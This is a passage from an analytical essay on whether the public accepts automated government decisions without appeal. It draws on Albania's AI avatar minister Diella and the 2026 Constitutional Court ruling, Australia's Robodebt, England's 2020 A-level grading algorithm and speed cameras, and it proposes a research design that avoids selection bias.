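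After the arrests, people who had trusted the institution behind the machine should have changed their minds, while people who had believed in the machine itself could reasonably have kept their view. A survey of Albanians before and after December 2025 would have shown which group was larger, but the press coverage quotes politicians, lawyers and academics and gives no such figures. Rama responded to the charges by saying that everyone would have to wait and see. A year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, described the appointment as ironic.

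IntelliNews reports that prosecutors in the investigation also suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders. If they are right, the appeals were a serious obstacle to the alleged scheme. If a government removed human discretion from tenders but left bidders no way to appeal, it would protect them from one kind of corruption and expose them to another.

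### A minister in name

Thirty-nine Democratic deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the president's decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. In Gazeta Telegraf's *Gazment Bardhi*, the opposition leader accuses the judges of breaking the law by taking too long.

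On 8 October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the request. The announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), states that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional order for exercising public powers, responsibility and accountability. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace such powers. The judges then considered three grounds on which they might have reviewed the decrees, and found that none applied:

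- They can review general rules, but the decrees affected only the prime minister.
- They can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute and it had not directly harmed them.
- They can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but here there was no actual office-holder.

The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's view that the virtual minister is a program and not a person with legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. Legally, Diella is a tool for processing tender data. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the court also found that the deputies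 had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

The government won because the court did not think the government had appointed a minister. The decrees stayed in force, but the ruling rejected the avatar's claim in parliament that it held a constitutional office like its human colleagues. An Albanian who felt legally bound by a future tender decision would owe obedience to the human authority that issued it. Tika feared that politicians could hide behind the algorithm. The ruling seems to make that harder in law, though they may still manage it in practice if the public still believes that the machine decides.

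The judges insisted on accountability but did not settle who could enforce it. More than a quarter of the members of parliament had brought the case, and the court would not examine the substance of their complaint. A company that lost a contract on Diella's recommendation might have a better claim to a hearing, since the decision would harm it directly. But no company could bring such a case while Diella had no part in tenders.

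The ruling is evidence of what judges think the law requires, but not of what the public believes. A citizen could fully agree with it and still want a machine to choose the contractors, or could admire Diella and still be relieved that Rama remained answerable for it.

### Losing the money or losing the hearing

The order of events in Australia and England suggests that people withdrew their support because of the results. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the start, and Ofqual had set out the principles of its approach months before August, but widespread anger came only when people received their debts and grades. On this reading, people will tolerate the lack of a hearing until a machine's decision harms them.

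But people seldom find out that they can't challenge a decision until they want to. A student who expected three As had no reason in May to study the rules on appeals. In August she learned on the same morning that she had lost her place at university and that she could not contest it. Her anger could have been about either, so its timing doesn't show which one caused it.

People who knew that their bad result was correct would provide better evidence. Some Robodebt recipients really had been overpaid, and some of the students would have done no better in an exam. If they resented the procedure as much as the people the system had wronged, mistakes could not explain their resentment. Only the speed cameras provide much evidence of this kind. Drivers who had broken the limit still thought that the system treated them unfairly, but the cameras kept their majority support despite such complaints.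 The lack of an encounter with an officer seems to be enough to cause resentment when the penalty is small, the measurement is accurate and a court is available. The British case does not show what would happen if no court were available.

None of the four cases matches the benefit case, in which a machine is highly accurate, imposes serious losses and allows no appeal. Robodebt and the A-level model made too many mistakes, people could challenge the cameras' decisions in court, and Diella had not decided any tenders.

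In Australia, the public learned the scale of the scheme's failure largely because other parts of the state had procedures for challenging and investigating it. Recipients could take the government to court, a class action made the numbers public, and a royal commission could compel officials to explain themselves. Without these procedures, the scheme would have made just as many mistakes, but far fewer people would have known about them. A machine whose decisions cannot be challenged could therefore keep a reputation for accuracy longer than one whose victims can sue, even if it is less accurate.

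### Systems that never made the news

Robodebt and the A-level grades are famous because they went wrong. Suppose 100 agencies adopt automated systems that allow no appeal, and only five produce results bad enough for newspapers to report. Someone who collects cases from the newspapers will find only systems that lost public support, and may conclude that people won't accept automated decisions without appeal. They would find the same five cases even if everyone were content with the other 95 systems.

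Governments use AI in many ways that the public rarely notices. Pillay reports that by the end of 2024, American federal agencies had listed over 1,700 uses of AI, more than twice as many as a year before. Many are clerical, such as taking notes or summarising documents, and few have caused a public dispute. The law professor Cary Coglianese told Pillay that people who grow used to AI in private life are likely to accept more of it from governments, and may even demand it.

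However, a lack of complaints doesn't show that people accept a system. In IE University's 2024 survey, most Europeans were unaware that their government's services used AI, and people can't object to a system they don't know about. Others may have lost a payment and blamed a caseworker. Many Robodebt recipients paid without protest for years, so anyone judging only by the lack of protest in 2018 could have thought the scheme was a success.

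Diella, by contrast, became famous before anything had gone wrong, but novelty also affects which cases get attention. Reporters came because a prime minister had put an avatar in traditional dress in front of parliament. A program that ranked bids in a back office would have attracted neither the reporters nor the desk-banging. The opposition was responding to Rama's performance as well as to the idea of a machine with power.

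A researcher could avoid these problems by using a government's own register of automated systems to draw a random sample of those that decide on money, licences or liberty, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The researcher would then ask people whom each system had recently decided for and against whether they knew a machine was involved, whether they thought its decision was correct, and whether they thought it had the right to decide. The researcher could also compare systems with and without an appeal process at similar error rates, though agencies that offer appeals may be better run in other ways.
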